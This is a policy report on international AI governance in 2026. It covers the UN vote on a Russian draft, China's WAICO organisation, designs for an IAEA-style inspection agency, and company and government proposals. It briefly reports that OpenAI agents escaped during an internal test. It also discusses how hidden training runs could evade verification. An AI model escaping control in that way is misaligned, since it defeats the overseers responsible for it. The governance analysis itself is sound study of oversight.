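Guterres has asked for more than the panel and the dialogue can provide. At the General Assembly in September he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked for such a framework within a year.

He explained the idea to the Security Council the next day. Under it, governments would agree on common baselines for the most capable systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to be accountable for what they build, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants already are.

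"Independent oversight" could mean anything from a second panel of experts to an agency with inspectors. The Assembly could create a panel by resolution within a year, but an agency would probably take longer, judging by past negotiations. Five years after the WHO's members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement, no country can sign it yet. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep the deadline.

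### The November vote

On 24 November, New York time, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, voted on a Russian draft resolution about AI governance. The UN's press release, dated the 25th, records 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and deal with support for the panel and the dialogue, but it does not propose an agency.

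| Decision | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the panel and dialogue (August 2025) | no vote | no vote | no vote |
| Appoint the panel's members (February 2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft in committee (November 2026) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The numbers mostly do not reflect a collapse in support for the UN's role in AI between February and November. In February the delegate of Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU's 27 members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. In November those four voted against the Russian draft, and Ireland objected to it on behalf of the EU. If all EU members voted as Ireland's statement implies, at least 31 of the 57 votes against came from governments that had publicly welcomed the panel.

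Opposition in principle came from the United States, and perhaps from Paraguay, the only other country to vote no in February. Even the American explanation in November was narrower than Kratsios's speech. The US delegate complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.

The EU objected to the timing and process. Ireland said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had begun to discuss the substance. That process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The review falls in the session that opens in September 2027, and the co-chairs of the second dialogue are supposed to consult governments beforehand and find common ground on priorities. A resolution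 passed now could settle some of the language in advance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

Procedural objections to Russia's draft may have hidden substantive ones. Resolution 79/325 opened the dialogue to companies and campaign groups, but Russia had told the Security Council that such talks should be between governments. Western delegates may have suspected that Russia wanted to move the UN's work in that direction. The draft's other sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, which probably hurt its chances, although the text also called on states to protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

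Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations, and accused Western states of trying to stop it. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making the rules. Yet Mexico, which voted in favour, asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. The EU wanted something similar, so some governments on opposite sides of the vote seem to agree about the two institutions.

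The vote is still a warning for anyone planning a treaty. Excluding abstentions, 79 of 136 votes (58%) were in favor of the Russian draft, short of the two-thirds that a treaty conference normally needs. A text from a less divisive sponsor would do better, but an agency would require far more of governments than this draft did, and even this draft did not keep the consensus of 2025.

Zambia abstained for a different reason, saying that developing countries, especially the least developed, had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027. A donor could meet that objection cheaply, as could the Assembly by giving the dialogue a travel budget. The full Assembly takes up the Russian draft in December. The result is unlikely to change much, since every member already had a vote in the committee.

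## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation for AI at the opening of the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, a month before the General Assembly agreed on the terms of its AI panel. The government presented it as a way to make the development and governance of AI more open, inclusive and equitable, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The IAEA took almost three years to go from Eisenhower's speech to an adopted statute, and the computing centre took more than five years to go from the first French proposal to a signed convention.

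### From speech to treaty

China did most of the visible work to set up the organization. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) traces the campaign to November 2025, when President Xi Jinping spoke at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. In June 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that preparations were accelerating and that all parties were welcome (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). Until the day of the signing, no country had publicly said it would join, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Any bargaining over the text therefore seems to have happened largely in private.

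Xi announced the new organisation the next day, when he opened the conference in person for the first time. More governments signed within weeks. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight that did so on 30 and 31 July. Diplomats posted to Beijing signed for six of them, which suggests joining took little preparation at home.

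China's foreign ministry confirmed the later total. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 9 November that 38 countries had become founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the briefing. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November, 113 days after Wang signed it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records the vote. A commentary in the state-run Economic Daily said China had moved quickly because AI was developing too fast for cooperation on governing it to wait, and because developing countries were badly underrepresented.

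The agreement is almost certainly not in force yet, because a treaty needs at least two parties and in early November China was the only one of the 38 known to have ratified. Guo said work was still under way to get the organisation running. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also described the organisation as preparing to become fully operational.

### What the organisation can do

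Under the treaty, as summarised by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair. Its headquarters are in Shanghai.

The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists more practical aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO is supposed to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work with one another, support open-source software and widen access to AI. Guo added that it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

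Under its published terms, WAICO promotes cooperation and training but has no right to inspect a laboratory, test a company's model or impose a rule on a member. Its work on technical standards comes closest to rule-making, and even voluntary standards can affect companies. If members agreed on one test for AI systems used in hospitals, and their health ministries bought only systems that passed it, a company would have to meet the test to sell to any of those ministries, although no treaty required it.

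The ministry's summary omits WAICO's governing organs, voting rule, dues, hosting terms with China, and the number of ratifications needed for entry into force. These details will largely determine how much influence China has over the organization.

At least 13 of the 38 founders are African. If each member had one vote and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the African members could block a decision by voting together, because the other 25 would be one vote short. If China had a veto or a weighted vote, their numbers would count for much less.

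The dues, however, could make WAICO dependent on China. On the UN scale, China owes 20% and Russia about 2%, while most of the other founders owe a small fraction of 1%. If WAICO copied that scale, China would probably owe around three-quarters of the total. The computing bureau IBI depended on three members for nearly 90% of its budget and closed after they left. China is unlikely to leave an organisation based in Shanghai, so the greater risk for WAICO is that other members will find it hard to disagree with the government that pays the staff and hosts the meetings.

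WAICO could open within months if its agreement needs few ratifications to take effect. A high threshold would show how many governments want the organisation enough to take the agreement through their own legal procedures, which is a better measure of support than a signature.

### Who signed and who stayed away

Reuters counted 10 African and 12 Asian signatories on the first day, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th.

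| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Total | 29 | 8 |

One more signature presumably brought the total from 37 to the ministry's 38.

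The United States did not sign. Reuters' breakdown of the first 29 signatories also rules out Canada, Britain and every EU member. Accounts of the signing do not name Japan, South Korea or India among the Asian signatories, and China would surely have publicised their signatures. Many governments that came to Shanghai did not sign either. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, more than three times the number of signatories.

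WAICO's members include Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies that work closely with Western governments as well as with China, so it is not a club of governments hostile to the West. But its 38 members make up about a fifth of the UN's membership, and most have little influence over how the most capable models are built.

### What members expect to gain

Most of the founding countries buy or download their AI. They care about what it costs, whether it works in their languages and whether they can run it on their own computers. A country like Togo has little chance of training a leading model, but it could use a shared open-source one if it had people who knew how to adapt it. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), so it can offer products as well as advice.

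The choice of signatories suggests the same interest. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, and Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also minister of AI. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI.

China's promises so far are modest. Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if they all went to the other 37 members, each would get about 27 places a year. Training 27 officials or engineers a year could help a small country, but it would not change who leads in AI.

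The other attraction is a say in the rules. Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to developing countries that feel shut out of decisions about AI. Their complaint is reasonable, because companies in a few countries make the leading systems and rich governments do much of the discussing of how to control them among themselves. The RCC said the new organisation should take account of countries still building their digital industries, as well as the technologically advanced ones.

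Whether members have real influence depends on the voting rule and on who drafts the standards. Drafting standards requires engineers who can attend meetings for years. China has many of them and most of the other founders have few, so Chinese experts could still write the standards even if every member has an equal vote.

### The case against

American critics were attacking China's diplomacy on AI before anyone signed the WAICO agreement. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that a country that sets standards for others helps its companies win markets abroad. Cheap, downloadable Chinese models are already spreading quickly. If Chinese rules spread too, Chinese companies will find exporting easier, while American companies will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

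Wong and Fedasiuk also object that Beijing has so far judged the safety of AI models mainly by whether they threaten the regime. One safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers subjects such as territorial claims. If WAICO adopted a similar benchmark, Chinese censorship could spread to products sold elsewhere.

The commercial worry is the more convincing of the two, because WAICO's work on standards and open-source software covers the areas where Chinese companies would benefit. A common standard could also help a Brazilian or Indonesian company sell abroad, though. Political censorship would be harder to spread through standards and software. Brazil, for example, has no reason to adopt a test of whether a chatbot repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan, and nothing published about WAICO would oblige it to.

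Wong and Fedasiuk concede that China's engagement may have been more show than substance, but expect it to win China goodwill anyway. They want the United States to join international talks on AI and shape the outcome. This advice is sensible for the UN's panel and dialogue, where American experts and companies already have influence, but less persuasive for WAICO. Washington could hardly expect an equal voice in an organisation that its main rival proposed, hosts and will probably fund, even though Beijing said that everyone was welcome.

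Another criticism is that WAICO competes with the UN. China Economic Review, summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called it a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The treaty refers to the UN Charter, but an organisation can follow the Charter's purposes without answering to the UN. WAICO's main tasks are also close to the technical standards exchange and training network that the UN's advisory body had recommended.

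When UNESCO and IBI overlapped in a similar way, the main funders chose UNESCO, the older organisation. This time the newer body has the financial advantage, because WAICO has a rich sponsor and the UN panel and dialogue have no budget of their own. A developing country with two or three AI officials might reasonably send them to the meetings that offer training and paid travel, even if it prefers the UN in principle.

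### Guterres in Shanghai

António Guterres attended the signing and posed with the ministers afterwards. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi proposed in 2023. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a say.

China could use this friendly reception to answer the charge that it was bypassing the UN. The reception had no legal effect, though, because WAICO could become a specialised agency only through an agreement that the General Assembly approved.

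Guterres probably attended for practical reasons. China supports the UN's work on AI, and staying away would have offended a government whose support he needed. But he does not seem to regard WAICO as a substitute for a UN system, since four months after the signing he was still asking governments for a framework with independent oversight. His remark about a seat for every nation could also be read as a criticism of WAICO, because most nations had not joined it.

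### Why it moved so quickly

WAICO had a single sponsor, China, which wanted the organization established. The president and the foreign minister both promoted the plan in public, and the annual Shanghai conference gave them a natural deadline for the signing. Ratification by China's legislature was never in much doubt. By contrast, the German campaign for a renewable energy agency stalled for years, partly because two parties in the government disagreed about it.

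There was also no public contest to host the headquarters. Germany had left the location of IRENA's headquarters open to attract members, but China could give up that bargaining tool because its funding and technology were probably a better reason to join than a chance to host.

The organization's modest powers probably mattered most. Governments could sign without opening a laboratory, changing a law or restraining their own companies. China didn't have to accept foreign inspectors either, which fits its insistence at the UN that each country should choose its own path. China also began with willing states, as IRENA's sponsors had.

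That membership would be a poor starting point for verification. The leading American companies are outside WAICO's reach, so most of the advanced models its inspectors could examine would be in China, and Beijing has shown no sign of wanting inspectors there. Members could add stronger duties later, as the IAEA's members did, but the states that joined for training and cheap software would have little reason to press China to accept those duties first.

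## Proposals for an AI inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

An inspection agency would have the powers that China left out of WAICO. In mid-2023, academics, companies, the pope and António Guterres all suggested an "IAEA for AI" (Belfield, 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Few explained what it would do, and many experts criticised the suggestion. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, responded with a detailed plan.

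### What the agency would do

Belfield's plan depends on how much equipment it takes to train a leading model. Training requires so many chips and so much electricity that governments need to watch only five to ten companies, and the buildings that house the chips are easier to watch than software.

The agency would start with a register of advanced chips and the large data centres that house them. Manufacturers would give each chip a unique number, and the agency would track each chip through every sale and carry out random audits. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

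A company planning a large training run would declare it. Governments usually define "large" by the number of calculations, and a 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶. If an advanced chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach that threshold in about 29 days. Before starting the run, the company would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators write. Government testers would examine the model during and after training, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and a regulator could hold back its release.

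To catch secret training, data centres would send the agency anonymised reports of how they use their chips. The agency could also send coded puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with undeclared work, without revealing what the work was. Eventually inspectors would visit, check whether anyone had tampered with the chips, and compare their findings with the reports.

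The agency would report breaches to its members, and the penalty would be losing access to chips. Belfield pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. The agency would also help its members use AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear power.

As a penalty, a chip ban would be weakest against the two countries that matter most. It would hurt countries that buy their chips abroad, but it would do much less to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, and less over time to China, which is building its own chip industry.

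Testing models before release would also miss some accidents. The July breakout of OpenAI's agents, for example, began in an internal test, before any release check would have taken place. To prevent a similar accident, the agency would have to monitor how companies use models internally, which it cannot learn from a register of chips.

### Certifying countries, capping training or sharing a laboratory

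In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the organisation would judge whether the regulation met an international standard. Other countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country. Belfield names ICAO, the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force as models for the proposal, and thinks it differs from an IAEA-style agency only in degree.

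Certifying countries would take fewer inspectors than inspecting companies directly, and would keep foreigners out of company laboratories. But the organisation's members would have to decide early on whether to certify the United States, which in 2026 preferred voluntary review of new models. If they refused, the organisation would probably lose the country with the leading companies, and if they agreed, the certificate would mean little.

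Stricter proposals would stop some AI training altogether. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of very capable AI, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban some research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes ways such a limit could be enforced. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities, and governments would track critical components. Chips would report on their own use, and auditors would visit data centres. Satellite images and energy records might reveal undeclared sites.

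A limit on training is harder to police than a safety standard. Quietly ignoring a testing rule gains a country some time, but training in secret while everyone else has stopped could give it a large lead. The potential gain from cheating grows as other countries comply better, so inspectors would have to be very sure of catching any large violation.

A joint laboratory would remove some of this temptation. Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed an "island", a highly secure international facility where all research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would take place. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported a similar "CERN for AI". Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that governments would still have to ban such research everywhere else and check that nobody was doing it. The laboratory would therefore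 need an inspection agency as well.

The laboratory would also put enormous power in one place, so its members would care a great deal about who ran it. In Belfield's version, the United States and its allies would run the project with companies, and agreements with adversaries would come last. China would probably see that as a rival to race against. Wasil thought the laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. Even 10 years now looks optimistic, since OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals for the next period.

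The designs also differ in who would bring governments together. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson for a UN agency that would open by 2028, starting with immediate talks between the United States and China. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2026) calls for the European Union to lead instead. Bayer's organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks and enforce its rules by licensing the online connections through which other software uses an AI model.

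Licensing those connections is a clever way to avoid needing a government's consent to inspections. But it would not cover companies that use a model internally, or people who run downloaded models on their own computers. Bayer would also divide the seats equally among industry, governments, researchers and civil society, and admits that the companies might capture the organisation.

### Which IAEA tools carry over

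Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a country's nuclear programme, and considers how feasible each would be. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

The most promising proposal is a database for AI like the one the IAEA keeps of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Software updates the IAEA's database twice a day, and analysts then check it. Independent researchers could build the AI version without permission from any government or company. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, since companies already publish safety reports on new models, though a company can leave out whatever it likes. The rating is low for a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre, because that requires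 an authority with the power to demand it.

The table compares seven of the IAEA's methods with what an AI agency might do.

| IAEA method | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Design information on nuclear plants | Plans and power supply of large data centres | A company can spread training over several sites |
| Lists of nuclear material | Lists of chips and other hardware | Smuggled or unregistered chips |
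| Material balance | Available computing compared with declared work | A small error at a very large site |
| Seals and cameras | Chips that resist tampering and report their use | Copies of a finished model |
| Dust samples | Past electricity records | They cannot show what a computer calculated |
| Satellite images and published sources | The same, with chip shipments added | Research that needs little equipment |
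| Voluntary reports | Companies' safety reports | Whatever the company omits |

The material balance carries over best, because inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing they could have done:

Computing unaccounted for = (number of chips × speed × time) − declared work − idle time

Accounting for computing has the same weakness as accounting for plutonium at a large plant, because a small percentage error can be a large amount. If inspectors could not account for 1% of a year's computing at a data centre with a million chips of the speed assumed earlier, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations would be missing, enough for a secret training run above the 2023 American threshold.

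The finished model is much harder to track. If somebody steals 8 kg of plutonium, the stock is 8 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the inspectors' count unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Belfield replies to those who call AI intangible that this is true of the finished model but not of the training, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. That is a good argument for inspecting before and during training, and it means that an agency that arrives afterwards has lost most of its advantage.

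A company could also split its training across sites to stay below the threshold. If ten sites each did a tenth of a 10²⁶-calculation run, none would reach it, so the agency would have to add up the computing used for each model across all sites. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a company could match a 10²⁶ model with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few companies, which would make this problem worse. The plan assumes that more computing will remain the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better methods or training across many sites changed that.

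*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) derives six layers of checks from a framework the IAEA uses. If inspectors met every subgoal perfectly, they could prove that a country had complied, but in practice they might conclude only that it was 90% likely. Overlapping checks make detection more likely, as they do for the IAEA. If six independent checks each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%. Real checks would be less independent, since several would rely on the same chip register.

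Companies will worry about their secrets, as American drug companies did over the biological weapons protocol. One answer is a test that shows the inspector only whether a company has complied. A model's weights (its parameters) are worth even more to a thief than a factory's layout, so security at the agency would matter as much as security at the company.

Much of this technology is still at the research stage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments strongly support an agreement and that some rich states will still try to cheat. It also accepts that the United States might not need an agreement if it kept its lead through chip export controls and very strong protection for its models. That alternative would do nothing about accidents at American companies and would leave other countries dependent on American regulation.

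### Iran, Syria and Russia

Even perfect inspections would not make governments act on the results. Wasil takes three cases from the IAEA and the OPCW.

Iran built a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. After whistleblowers exposed it, the IAEA found Iran in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States badly weakened the deal in 2018 by withdrawing and bringing back its own sanctions.

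Inspectors also did their job in Syria's case. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council, but when Wasil wrote that November, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation.

Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, adds that inspectors may miss the decisive fact even if they establish most of the others. Almost everyone agreed that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but the United States and Israel disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb. An AI agency could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but the largest thousand would be much harder. It might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because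 it was slowing research.

AI may also leave less time to respond to a violation than nuclear weapons do. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb to give diplomats that time. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who supports the idea of an agency, thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, minutes or seconds, though nobody knows yet. Even the training run described earlier, which took 29 days, would have finished before most international organisations had arranged a meeting about it.

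Supporters have several replies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the inspection system survived the Cold War, North Korea's withdrawal and years of Iranian violations, although consequences for Iran took decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's secret plants, though whistleblowers exposed the programme first and inspectors then confirmed it. Wasil thinks a trusted body's findings are valuable even when governments disagree about how to respond, and that an AI agreement need only last until researchers learn how to control advanced systems. Brundage argues that chips are easier to track than nuclear material, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

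These replies are convincing for most countries, most of the time. Governments generally agree that AI should not escape control or help terrorists, and inspections would reassure each of them that the others were taking basic precautions. The replies are weaker for the United States, China and Russia, which can veto any Security Council response to a report about themselves. An AI agency could probably report publicly that one of these countries was breaking the rules, but it could not force that country to stop.

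### National AI safety institutes

Belfield does not expect governments to found the agency in one step. AI safety institutes, which are government offices that test advanced models, would do the early work. Britain and the United States began to set up theirs in 2023, and in 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of them. The American office, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

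Under Belfield's plan, the institutes would first test the models due in 2025, then share data and agree on methods. If several institutes settled on the best way to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and their governments wrote that method into law, it would become an international standard without a treaty. The regular AI summits would then agree on safeguards. After that, someone would check whether companies were keeping their promises, at first only by looking at whether they had published what they said they would. Inspections of data centres would come last.

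The institutes' tests could also help answer an objection to modelling an AI agency on the IAEA. The IAEA was founded after Hiroshima had shown the danger of nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* records that critics see no similar agreement about the dangers of AI. Belfield replies that testing would replace speculation with evidence.

Companies also have a reason to like the network, because one common test is cheaper than a dozen different ones. But the institutes work for their own governments. Brundage thinks an agency needs credibility as much as access, and that this credibility requires an international staff whom all sides regard as neutral. Beijing would hardly accept CAISI's word that an American model was safe, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese institute. China did not join the network in 2024, so the institutes cannot do for the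 two countries what the IAEA did for the superpowers.

The summits have also moved away from the role Belfield gave them. At New Delhi in February 2026, the emphasis shifted from safety to spreading and using AI, according to Brookings (2026). The United States endorsed the declaration there, which suggests it may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal institutions. The network therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving and agreeing on tests, but much less chance of becoming an inspectorate.

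### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI's 2023 post went further than the company's later proposals for an international body. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority that would cover only projects above a set level of capability or computing power. Smaller projects would need no licences or audits, and each country would decide what an AI may say. Companies would begin by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. The post also suggested that governments could run a joint project, or agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth in AI capability.

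When Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, he wanted a body able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. The IAEA is an odd model for a body meant to adapt quickly, because its short-notice visits to undeclared places became possible only in 1997, forty years after its founding.

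In a press briefing in May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane discussed a US-led body that would include China. According to Bloomberg, he suggested connecting CAISI with other countries' safety institutes and compared the result to the IAEA. OpenAI did not publish his comments as a plan. Within the US, the company wanted the government to require testing of the most advanced models, while the administration was preparing a voluntary scheme. A month after the briefing, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of these models.

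The forum that Altman proposed in July would also offer AI technology to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. That resembles the bargain that drew countries into the IAEA. SiliconANGLE noted that Altman left open how the rules would be enforced, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred stricter rules, closer to those of the American aviation regulator.

OpenAI's proposal of 21 September asked for less, calling on the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for advanced AI, including systems that help to build their own successors. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the effort would build on the institutes of ten countries, including Kenya and India, and work through CAISI and national industry bodies. The standards would cover how to measure automated research inside companies, when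 a person must review it, and how to classify and report incidents. They would not involve licences or "mandatory prerelease review", and each government would decide whether to adopt them. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) noted that Washington was meanwhile discussing a possible AI hotline with Beijing.

Two days later Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that people could keep control of it. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted common tests so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels between governments and technical experts. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity, and that managing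 it was too big a task for any one company. Both promised to slow down if they saw a threat. But *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to pace itself.

Between 2023 and September 2026, OpenAI went from proposing an authority that could inspect companies and restrict their products to proposing standards that governments could ignore, while its models became far more capable. The most charitable explanation is that OpenAI was being realistic, since the White House had made clear that it would reject a global regulator and might accept a standards network. A less charitable one is that voluntary standards suit a company that would otherwise face inspectors. Both are probably partly true, and the company did promise that September to argue for international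 agreement on when development should slow or stop (OpenAI).

On 30 November Altman and Brockman returned to the subject of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a laboratory show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, and that this had hurt its competitive position. It argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

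The proposal creates no agency. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check that laboratories comply, or provide for a penalty. Perplexity would be fairly simple to check if an outsider could run a secret set of texts through every company's models, including the unreleased ones. Without that access, each laboratory would have to trust the scores its rivals reported.

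## Government proposals for a coalition on advanced AI

In the autumn of 2026, several governments made plans that did not depend on a treaty open to every country. Canada wants a small board modelled on one that oversees banks. The leaders of Norway and Finland want global supervision. France rallied governments and companies behind a set of commitments, and Britain is preparing principles for the G20, which it chairs in 2027. The United States asked G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, then agreed on a direct channel with China.

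### Canada's technology stability board

In mid-September Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about such a board, which would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

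G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis, to replace a looser forum from 1999. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the European Union, along with organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. It has no founding treaty. It is an association under Swiss law, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. A few dozen staff work in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which pays most of the board's costs.

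The FSB's yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy shows how such a body can still affect what companies do. Regulators agree on a way to score banks by measures such as size and cross-border business. The FSB then publishes the list, and each bank on it must hold extra capital worth 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 1.5% surcharge needs another $15 billion. Each bank's own regulator enforces the requirement under national law, because the FSB cannot, and FSB members review one another's progress.

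Much of the FSB's other work is less forceful. In June 2026 it asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

Solomon's board would have models tested before release, whereas the FSB never examines a bank itself. This requires expert staff, secure computers and access to the model. The board could hire its own testers, but it would then be a much larger organisation than the FSB. Or it could leave the testing to national AI safety institutes and compare their results, which is closer to Carney's description but gives the board little to do in countries without a capable institute.

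A secretariat of 40 people, at $250,000 each, would cost $10 million a year, which Canada could pay alone. Britain's latest budget set aside £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Even if only a tenth of that went on testing, the testing alone would cost several times as much as the secretariat.

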